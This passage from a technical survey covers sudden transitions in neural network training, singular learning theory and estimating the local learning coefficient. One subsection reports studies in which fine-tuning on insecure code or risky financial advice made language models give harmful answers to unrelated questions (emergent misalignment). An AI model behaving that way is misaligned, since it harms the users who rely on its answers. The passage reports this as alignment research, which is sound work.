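where f is the loss at step t. They describe this as the start of the breakthrough. But when a loss falls from 1 to 0, the expression is negative where the drop begins and positive where it ends, so as printed the formula finds the end. Some of the breakthroughs it places after step 1,000 may have begun earlier.

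They also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They removed the directions that raised the average loss, which left 26 of 30, and 22 of those had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists. These two kinds of phrase resemble the opposing groups of images that Rosenfeld and Risteski found. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

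These results show sudden changes in parts of the loss, but they don't establish that the model's abilities changed suddenly. A token's loss can fall sharply along one direction while rising along another, so the model's prediction for that token may barely change. The descriptions of the language groups are also partly subjective, since Kangaslahti and colleagues refined them by hand after reading typical examples. They tested only small models, and the Hessian calculations and frequent checkpoints would take a lot of computing resources for larger ones. They also acknowledge that a single direction may mix several concepts.

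### Whether the suddenness comes from the measure

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a model. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve smoothly on a continuous measure, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) summarise in *An Emergent Mirage*. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 3% and then to 35%. The score seems to leap although the model improved steadily. The same happens with grokking in the linear model if answers within 0.1 of the target count as right. The test error shrinks smoothly, but the accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at about step 4,600.

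The choice of time axis can also exaggerate a jump. In Power and colleagues' division experiment, most of the improvement on new entries happened between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. That interval is 90% of the run, but it looks brief on a logarithmic axis.

The choice of metric doesn't explain every case of sudden learning. The test loss in Nanda and colleagues' experiment is continuous, and it still dropped suddenly. Olsson and colleagues also measured the benefit from earlier text as a difference between losses, with no threshold for a right answer. In the parity task, both loss and accuracy had a long plateau.

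A smooth average loss also can't show whether individual abilities improve gradually or suddenly. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding by Wei and others that large language models improve abruptly on many benchmarks as they grow, while their cross-entropy loss falls smoothly. Each ability could have improved gradually, with the benchmarks creating the jumps, or the abilities could have appeared suddenly at different model sizes, with the average smoothing them out. Distinguishing these explanations requires a continuous score on the particular task.

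Progress measures support part of the objection, because they show that something was improving gradually before the jump. But a gradual internal change can still cause an abrupt change in behaviour, which matters to anyone who relies on the model's answers.

### Abrupt changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour abruptly. In 2025, Betley and others found that training language models to write insecure code made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and others then reported that the model's behaviour and the direction in which its weights moved both changed suddenly during this kind of training.

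Rao and colleagues tested how robust this is by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices of limited rank. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

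Harmful answers became much more common soon after training on risky advice began, and far rarer after only 40 examples of safe advice. The third phase did not bring them back. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the third phase could make the model misaligned again.

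They also checked whether the weights changed direction when the behaviour changed. Their measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, so it didn't consistently track the model's behaviour. The gradients had only one clear spike, at about the same step, which they considered spurious.

The objection about measures also applies here. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the alignment scores of many coherent answers drifted from 35 to 25 together, the share of misaligned answers would jump. But Rao and colleagues argue that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure that could replace such scores.

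Evidence on how loss relates to emergent misalignment comes from finished models. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models fine-tuned with different LoRA ranks. Evaluation loss fell steadily as the rank increased, but misalignment was highest at intermediate ranks, so models with lower loss were not consistently more or less misaligned.

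## Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

Nanda and colleagues could follow progress while the loss curve was flat only because they had already worked out the finished network's algorithm. The learning coefficient can be used without knowing the algorithm. It measures how degenerate a solution is, meaning how much room the parameters have to change while the loss stays low. Two solutions with the same loss can have different learning coefficients. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

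### Why classical statistics fails for neural networks

The theory treats a network as a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible target. Suppose the two-parameter network models the target as abx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The negative log-probability of a target is then half the squared error plus a constant, so the loss ½(ab − 1)² fits the theory without modification. Cross-entropy also fits, because it is already a negative log-probability.

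Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probabilities and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. For the two-parameter network, this matrix is the response part of the Hessian. It always has a zero eigenvalue because raising *a* by a tiny percentage and lowering *b* by the same percentage leaves the output unchanged. The network therefore fails both conditions.

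Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix of a many-layered network is degenerate, and that the Hessian is also degenerate wherever the network reproduces the true distribution. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular.

Classical statistics assumes a single best parameter setting, around which the loss curves upward in every direction. With enough data, the Bayesian posterior is then close to a narrow Gaussian centred on that setting. The volume under this Gaussian is proportional to 1/√(det H), where H is the Hessian of the loss. At every solution of the two-parameter network, det H is zero, so the formula gives an infinite volume. The real posterior is a ridge along the curve ab = 1, so a Gaussian centred on one point is a poor approximation.

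### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Volume still works as a measure if we count low-loss parameters directly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start with a minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it. They define V(ε) as the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

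Here λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, and it is always a rational number. (Values from different papers can differ by a factor of two. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), for example, the threshold is twice the learning coefficient.)

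One can also read λ as an amount of information. Singling out a region that fills a fraction f of the ball takes −log₂ f bits, so a region that fills an eighth of it takes three bits. If m = 1, halving the permitted error ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so each halving takes λ more bits.

For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Halving the distance to the minimum takes one bit per parameter and divides a quadratic loss by four. Halving the loss therefore takes half a bit per parameter, or d/2 bits in total.

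The table gives the areas for four simple losses, inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 0.11 | 0.0035 | ¾ | 1 |
| x² | 0.40 | 0.040 | ½ | 1 |
| a²b² | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ | 2 |

The first region is a disc with area πε. In the second, x can reach √ε and y can reach ε^(1/4), so the area is proportional to ε^(3/4). The third is a strip of width 2√ε that runs the full height of the square.

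The last loss is that of the two-parameter network with target y = 0, apart from a factor of ½. It is zero on both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross with area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε is the same as for the strip, but the extra logarithm makes m equal to 2. At points on the axes other than the origin, such as (1, 0), only one valley passes through, so m is 1.

In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) lists rules that shorten such calculations. If the loss is a sum of terms that involve separate parameters, its coefficient is the sum of the terms' coefficients. If it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. For example, x² has a coefficient of ½ and y⁴ has ¼, so x² + y⁴ has ¾.

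The rules also apply to a small neural network from Watanabe's 2012 paper, with three parameters and the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c with u = ab + c preserves volumes and turns the loss into u² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes ½ to λ, and the second contributes ¼, the smaller of ½ (from a²) and ¼ (from b⁴). So λ is ¾ at the origin, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

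For harder cases, one looks for coordinates in which the loss is a product of powers. With x = r²s and y = r, the loss x² + y⁴ becomes r⁴(1 + s²), and a small area dx dy becomes r² dr ds. In general, a coordinate that appears in the loss with power 2k and in the volume with power h has the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it at one point. In this example, r has the ratio (2 + 1)/4 = ¾, as before. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates exist if the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. But *Dead Directions* (2026) notes that finding them is not practical for typical neural networks.

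### What the Hessian and the sharpness leave out

The losses x², x² + y⁴ and x² + y⁶ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but different learning coefficients λ. For x² + y⁶, λ is ⅔.

At a minimum with d parameters and a Hessian of rank R, each direction with positive curvature contributes ½ to λ. The remaining directions together contribute between 0, if the loss is constant along them, and (d − R)/4, if it rises with the fourth power of the distance from the minimum. With a million parameters and a rank of 1,000, λ could be anywhere from 500 to 250,250.

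The sharpness has the opposite problem, because it can vary enormously while λ stays the same. Near a solution (a, b) of the two-parameter network, the parameters with a loss below ε form a strip along the curve ab = 1, with a width of about

2√(2ε/(a² + b²))

For ε = 0.0001, the strip is 0.020 wide at (1, 1) and 0.0028 wide at (10, 0.1). Halving ε narrows it by a factor of √2 at both points, so λ is ½ everywhere on the curve. The sharpness a² + b² affects only the constant c.

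Lau and colleagues prove a general version of this. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates scales small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it can change c but not λ or m. The rescaling that Dinh and co-authors used to argue against sharpness therefore does not change the learning coefficient.

Two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients. Take the network b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), with uncorrelated inputs and a target of zero, so that the loss is ½b²(a₁² + a₂²). The settings (a₁, a₂, b) = (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both output zero for every input. Near the first, the loss rises only when b changes, and λ is ½. Near the second, it rises when either a₁ or a₂ changes, and λ is 1. No smooth change of coordinates turns one neighbourhood into the other. The LLC therefore describes a parameter setting and its surroundings, not just the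 function the network computes. Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes the whole model and equals the smallest LLC among the global minima, which is ½ here.

### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because it determines how much posterior probability a region of parameter space receives. After n examples, the posterior density at w is proportional to

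φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w))

where Lₙ is the training loss and φ is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Integrating this expression over a region gives the region's unnormalised mass Z, and the free energy is F = −log Z. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 1, its mass is e ≈ 2.7 times as large. Watanabe proved that

F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

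where w* is the best setting in the region and O(1) stands for a random term that does not grow with n.

A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. Write the loss at w as the loss at w* plus an excess K(w). The factor e^(−nK) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. The integral therefore roughly measures the volume of parameters with an excess loss below 1/n:

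Z ≈ e^(−nLₙ(w*)) V(1/n) ≈ c e^(−nLₙ(w*)) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to compare models. BIC adds a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter. With 10,000 examples, its penalty for the two-parameter network is 9.2, while the correct value is 4.6.

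This argument ignores the difference between training loss and population loss. On a random sample, the excess loss is K − ξ√(K/n), where ξ is a random quantity of order 1. Where K is about 1/n, both terms multiplied by n are of order 1, so the noise changes only the O(1) term. But defining ξ requires dividing by √K, which is zero at the solutions. Watanabe solved this by using Hironaka's coordinates, in which the division can be done exactly.

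The proof requires independent examples, a bounded set of parameters, an analytic model and a prior that is positive at the solution. ReLU networks are only piecewise analytic, so the standard proof does not cover them directly. The local version also requires that no other minimum in the region be more degenerate than w*.

A further condition is that the average per-example gap in loss between w and w* must be at least some fixed fraction of the average squared gap. Watanabe notes that this holds if the model can represent the true distribution or is regular, but can fail otherwise.

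For example, suppose a model with one parameter w predicts the point (w, w²) in the plane, while the data are scattered around (0, ½) with unit noise. The best setting is w = 0, and the average gap near it is ½w⁴. But the gap on a single example fluctuates by about w, so its average square is about w². As w approaches 0, the average gap therefore falls below any fixed fraction of the average square. Real data rarely match a model exactly, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for such data.

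### A switch between two solutions

The formula trades loss against degeneracy. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20. If we ignore the smaller terms, their free energies are as follows.

| Examples n | A: 0.10n + 5 log n | B: 0.09n + 20 log n | Region with more posterior mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 228 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,084 | A |
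| 14,400 | 1,488 | 1,488 | about equal |
| 20,000 | 2,050 | 1,998 | B |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,230 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 15 log n, near n = 14,400. The switch is abrupt. At 10,000 examples, A's region has over 10¹⁶ times as much mass as B's, and at 20,000, B's has over 10²² times as much as A's. The crossing point is uncertain because a difference of 10 between the ignored constants would move it by about 1,100 examples.

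Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe such a switch as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. They also warn against confusing n with training time. The table compares posteriors for datasets of different sizes, whereas a training run uses one dataset throughout. Gradient descent also may not follow the posterior at all.

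If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ dominates as the number of examples, n, grows. The ratio of their masses grows like n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With coefficients of 5 and 6 and a million examples, the more degenerate region has about a million times as much mass, ignoring constant factors.

Sharpness has a much weaker influence. Along the curve ab = 1, with a uniform prior, the posterior mass per unit of length is proportional to the width of the strip. It is about seven times as large at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), however much data there is. The posterior therefore favours flat solutions over sharp ones of equal degeneracy, but only by a constant factor.

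The preference for degenerate solutions also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant, is zero at singular parameters. Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2, so degenerate solutions lose their advantage.

### What a low coefficient means for new data

Watanabe also derived how well a Bayesian model predicts new data. It averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. On average over possible training sets, its loss on a new example is

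L(w*) + λ/n

plus smaller terms. This follows from the free energy, because the expected loss on the next example is the amount by which one more example raises the expected free energy. The term λ log n then rises by λ log((n + 1)/n) ≈ λ/n. With 10,000 examples, a coefficient of 5 adds 0.0005 to the best possible loss, and a coefficient of 20 adds 0.002.

A region with more posterior mass can predict worse than one with less. If we treat the regions around A and B as separate models, their expected losses at n = 5,000 are 0.101 and 0.094, so B predicts better even though A has nearly all the mass. B starts predicting better at n = 1,500, but the posterior doesn't switch to B until n = 14,400. This is because the free energy adds up the losses from predicting each example from the ones before it, so B first has to make up for its higher losses on the early examples.

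The result concerns Bayesian averaging and doesn't carry over to a single trained network. When one instead picks the parameters that best fit the training data, Watanabe's formulas give a lower training loss but a higher population loss. The excess population loss then depends on the largest random fluctuation over the set of solutions, so a large set gives more opportunities to overfit. λ also doesn't determine the gap between training and test loss, which depends on a second quantity called the singular fluctuation.

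It is tempting to read a low λ as a sign that the network has learned something simple. Lau and colleagues give a counterexample, partly in reply to a 2023 critique by Skalse. A model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 outputs

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ copies the input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the output changes in proportion to the distance from 1, so the squared loss is quadratic and λ is ½. Near w = 0 the output changes with w⁸ and the loss with w¹⁶, so λ is only 1/16. The lookup table has the lower coefficient, although it takes far longer to describe. Lau and colleagues regard the example as contrived and think that λ may track simplicity better in real networks, but they leave this open.

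### Exact values

The most extensive exact results are for deep linear networks. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates an earlier paper's formula for the global learning coefficient. The formula assumes that the target is a linear function the network can represent, as *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains.

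Let r be the rank of the target, and let Mₛ be the width of layer s minus r, counting the inputs and outputs as layers. The formula uses a group of ℓ + 1 of the narrowest layers. The sum T of their M values must be at least ℓ times the M of every layer in the group, and less than ℓ times the M of every layer outside it. Then

λ = ½r(inputs + outputs − r) + T²/(4ℓ) − ¼ΣMₛ² + q(ℓ − q)/(4ℓ)

m = q(ℓ − q) + 1

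where the sum runs over the group, and q is T minus ℓ times the largest whole number below T/ℓ. The first term is half the number of values one can freely choose in a matrix of rank r. If any layer has a width of exactly r, the other terms vanish. This is the case for the two-parameter network with target y = x, where all widths and the rank are 1, so λ = ½. With target y = 0, the rank is 0 and the group contains all three layers. Then T = 3, ℓ = 2 and q = 1, which gives λ = ½ and m = 2, as in the direct calculation.

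The table applies the formula to networks in which every layer has a width of 10 and the target has rank 2.

| Weight matrices | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 38 | 1 |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 36 | 1 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 800 | 36 | 65 |

With one matrix the model is regular, and λ is half the number of parameters. More matrices add parameters but no new functions, and λ falls until it levels off at 36. Lau and colleagues found the same decline with depth in randomly generated linear networks. Adding biases to the layers increases λ by only half the number of outputs, because together they only shift each output by a constant.

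Individual solutions can have higher coefficients than these. In the network with two matrices, a solution whose first matrix is invertible has an LLC of 50 instead of 42, because changing the second matrix alone can produce any nearby linear function, so the loss rises in 100 independent directions. Lau and colleagues don't expect the LLCs of a linear network's global minima to differ much, though they say they are not certain.

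Exact values for non-linear networks are rarer. Cullen and colleagues derive one for networks with a single hidden layer that squares its inputs. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, a typical solution has

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

until K is so large that the network can represent every function of this type. Each unit has d + p weights, but one degree of freedom drops out because doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged. With 14 inputs and 7 outputs, each unit therefore contributes 10 to λ, compared with 10.5 in a regular model. Networks of this kind are far less degenerate than deep linear ones, at least at typical solutions.

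*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes λ exactly at the origin for any two-parameter polynomial loss with rational coefficients. No comparable method exists for large networks, so researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near a trained solution, and use the exact values to check the estimates.

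## Estimating the learning coefficient in trained networks

Lau and colleagues estimate the learning coefficient by moving the parameters at random near a trained solution and recording how much the loss rises. If many nearby settings have almost the same loss, the rise is small, and so is the estimate.

### From a volume to an average

Let w* be the solution and Lₙ the training loss on n examples. The method draws parameter settings w with a probability proportional to

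exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the second is a Gaussian pull that keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)]

This gives λ if the volume of settings with an excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ and the pull is weak. The probability density of a sample's excess loss at ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε). This distribution has mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ.

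Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe showed that the average of nLₙ(w) at this value agrees with the free energy to leading order. The free energy is about nLₙ(w*) + λ log n, so subtracting nLₙ(w*) and dividing by log n gives λ again. With 10,000 examples, β is 0.109 and nβ is 1,086.

Standard sampling methods compute the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is too slow for large networks. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes a gradient step on a small random batch and adds noise:

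w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ

Here L_B is the loss on the batch, η is the step size, and ξ is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1. One step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD. The method discards the early steps and averages the remaining batch losses, which the gradient computation has already produced.

### Choosing the settings

The samples' loss exceeds the minimum by λ/(nβ) on average, where λ is the learning coefficient. If nβ is 1,000, a coefficient of 50 gives a rise of 0.05, while a coefficient of 5,000 gives a rise of 5, which would ruin most language models. A larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum but requires smaller steps.

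The pull γ keeps the samples near the solution, but it also biases the estimate. For a quadratic loss, a direction of curvature κ contributes

½ nβκ / (nβκ + γ)

which is close to the correct value of ½ only if γ is much smaller than nβκ. The table applies this to two solutions of the two-parameter network, with 10,000 examples. The true coefficient is ½ at both.

| γ | Typical distance moved along the valley | Estimate at (1, 1) | Estimate at (10, 0.1) |
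|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.478 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.458 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.049 |

A strong pull toward the solution makes the estimate depend on sharpness, which has no effect on the true coefficient. A weak pull lets the sampler move far from the solution.

The step size has an upper limit, as in gradient descent. Each step multiplies the displacement along a direction by 1 − η(nβκ + γ)/2, so η must be below 4/(nβκ + γ). With a weak pull, the limit is about 0.0018 at (1, 1). A step size of 0.001 is safe there, but noise can carry the parameters along the valley to (2, 0.5), where the curvature is 4.25 and the limit is only 0.0009. Exploring the flat direction can therefore make the sampler unstable.

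Very small steps require long chains. With η = 0.00001 and γ = 100, the sampler's position largely stops depending on its starting point after about 90 steps in the steep direction at (1, 1), but this takes about 2,000 steps along the valley floor.

### Checks against known values

Using random batches removes the formal guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested whether this matters by comparing SGLD with a method that uses the full dataset. They used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

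Furman and Lau also tested deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient. They report that their estimates accurately matched the formula. However, they estimated the coefficient at randomly generated solutions, while the formula gives the smallest value among all solutions. In the earlier example with two 10 × 10 matrices, the coefficient is 50 at some solutions, so a correct estimate there would be 19% higher than the formula's value of 42.

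Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate. They constructed the most degenerate solutions for networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They constructed less degenerate solutions only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the coefficients of such solutions becomes too slow in larger networks.

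In a comparison of five samplers at many step sizes, each sampler got the average estimate right at some step size, but many ordinary SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, two versions of SGLD that adapt the step for each parameter, were accurate over a wider range. They were also better at ranking solutions by their coefficients, which matters more than exact values when researchers compare checkpoints.

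Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When its step size was too large, the loss spiked and the estimates rose far above half the number of parameters, the theoretical maximum. Adam-SGLD got worse gradually, without an obvious warning. Similarly, in a small language model with four attention layers, RMSProp-SGLD returned no valid number when the steps were too large, while ordinary SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one.

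The errors also depended on the solution. Ordinary SGLD consistently underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at the others. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate ones. Either bias could exaggerate the difference between two solutions, even when the estimates rank them correctly.

For ordinary networks, there are no exact values to check the estimates against. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and better test accuracy, although most of the training losses fell to almost zero. The estimate therefore distinguished models with nearly the same training loss. But these settings can also make solutions flatter, and with a finite pull toward the trained weights, flatter solutions get lower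 estimates even if their true coefficients are equal.

### Where practice departs from the theory

The definition of λ requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss. Most checkpoints are saved while training is still reducing the loss, so they are not minima of any loss. If the sampler reaches nearby points with lower loss, the estimate can be negative. In the two-parameter network, starting at a point whose loss is 0.001 above the minimum lowers the estimate by nβ × 0.001 ≈ 1.1, from 0.5 to about −0.6.

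The method also uses the same data to find w* and to measure the rise in loss around it. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no harm from it in their experiments.

Another problem is that λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, while any practical estimate uses a finite rise in loss. A direction might be almost flat at the scale the samples cover but curve upward at a smaller scale, or the reverse.

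There is also little theoretical reason to trust the sampler. General proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the origin. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever N is at least 2. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that the full-gradient version of the sampler diverges when the gradient grows this fast. They regard SGLD's success near known solutions as an unexplained observation.

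### A comparison with a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested these measurements on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. They divided the model into 144 components: the eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each of its 16 layers. An MLP is a block that processes each token separately.

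The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings with four types of nested brackets. The final model did this 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which the rules usually also allowed. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Removing each component's output and measuring the effect identified a circuit of 26 components without using any geometry. Some components encode the brackets and track which are open, and others read the bracket type needed next and produce the answer. Removing the signals that represent the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random signals of the same dimension left it at about 60%.

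They then ran SGLD for 160 steps with several settings on four checkpoints, using five individual components and the whole model. The table gives median distances relative to the typical size of a weight, and the whole model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint. That loss is 1.38 with the weights unchanged.

| Setting | nβ | γ | η | Distance moved | Loss while sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
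| Standard | 636 | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger steps | 636 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 3.42 |
| Strong pull | – | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 1.41 |

With standard settings, the weights moved by about three to seven times their typical size. Noise alone explains this, since 160 steps with η = 10⁻⁵ add noise of about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04 to each weight, which is larger than most of the weights. The gradient also trained the model on the bracket strings, so its loss often fell below the starting value. At least 21 of the 24 combinations of checkpoint and component gave negative estimates.

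A strong enough pull toward the trained weights kept the model's predictions nearly unchanged, but it also overwhelmed the gradient, so the samples contained almost no information about the loss. Other studies' estimates may not have the same problem, because these chains were short and the dataset had only 5,475 scored positions. But researchers should check how far their samples move before treating an estimate as local.

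### Measuring inside a safe region

To avoid the problem, Ji and colleagues changed one component at a time and accepted only small changes that left accuracy, loss and predicted probabilities almost the same. They replaced the usual loss with a measure of how far the predictions moved from those of the unchanged checkpoint. This distance is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of it.

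The Hessian of this distance is the Fisher matrix. For a quadratic approximation with eigenvalues μᵢ, the estimate becomes

½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ)

where s is nβ/γ, with each weight measured relative to its typical size. Suppose there are two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.01. With s = 1 the estimate is 0.255, almost all of it from the larger eigenvalue. With s = 10,000 it is 0.995, and the two contribute almost equally. A small s therefore gives a multiple of the Fisher trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, while a large s roughly counts the directions that affect the predictions.

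In Pythia-1B, this count never levelled off, so there was no stable value to report as λ. It grew about sixteenfold between s = 10,000 and s = 1,000,000 because more weakly curved directions came into range.

Ji and colleagues compared these measures with the effect of removing each component. They used partial rank correlations, which compare the order of the values after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The table shows median correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next. The last column uses the median removal effect across the whole model instead of each component's own effect.

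| Measure | Component's own effect | Median effect across the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count at s = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace followed changes in the component's importance, but it followed the trend across the model almost as well, so it gives only limited information about which component is becoming important. The count was more specific, but its correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 circuit components. The sensitivity measure did best, which is unsurprising because removing a component means scaling its output to zero.

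The learning coefficient can stay the same while a component of the network becomes more important. Suppose a component's output is cθ, the trained value of θ is 1, and the loss is ½c²(θ − 1)². The learning coefficient is ½ for every non-zero c, because the loss constrains only one direction. But setting θ to zero raises the loss by 0.5 if c = 1 and by 4.5 if c = 3.

Measuring components separately can also miss what they do together. The eight attention heads in the first layer partly substitute for one another. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the summed effects of removing each head individually, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight at once.

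At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated the coefficients with a more careful sampler whose results passed standard convergence checks. Ranking the components by these estimates gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of removing each one, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The 0.64 correlation is also weak evidence about degeneracy, because the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997.

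### Beyond curvature

The learning coefficient depends in principle on more than the Hessian, but in Pythia-1B, terms beyond the quadratic one contributed very little to the estimate within the safe region. Their median share was 0.032% at s = 10,000. The estimate could still add information beyond the sharpness or the trace, because it counts directions instead of measuring only how steep they are, but one can calculate almost all of it from the Fisher eigenvalues.

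When ordinary SGLD left the safe region, its estimates did reflect more than curvature, since they had a correlation of 0.50 with the average fourth-power term after adjusting for the Fisher trace. That term mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model and did not identify important components. The SGLD estimates also correlated with how well a linear readout of the model's activations could recover the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. This correlation was 0.46 for the values but only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so it may reflect two slow trends more than a shared event.

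The clearest local signal beyond curvature came from pairs of components. Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the model's response to changing another. This measure correlated only weakly with the extra effect of removing both components together, at about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

These findings come from one model and mostly from one artificial task. Ji and colleagues cite two projects that applied the learning coefficient or related methods to larger models. Urdshals and others studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet studied a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the second project used susceptibilities to reduce its biases. According to Ji and colleagues, no independently identified circuit was available for comparison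 at this scale. The calculations are therefore feasible for models with billions of parameters, but these projects don't show how accurately the estimates describe the loss landscape.

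## Stages of training found by tracking the learning coefficient

A single estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) is hard to check, but the way estimates rise and fall during training may still be informative. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the training of two small transformers and used the curves to divide training into stages. They then looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure during those stages.

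### Finding the boundaries

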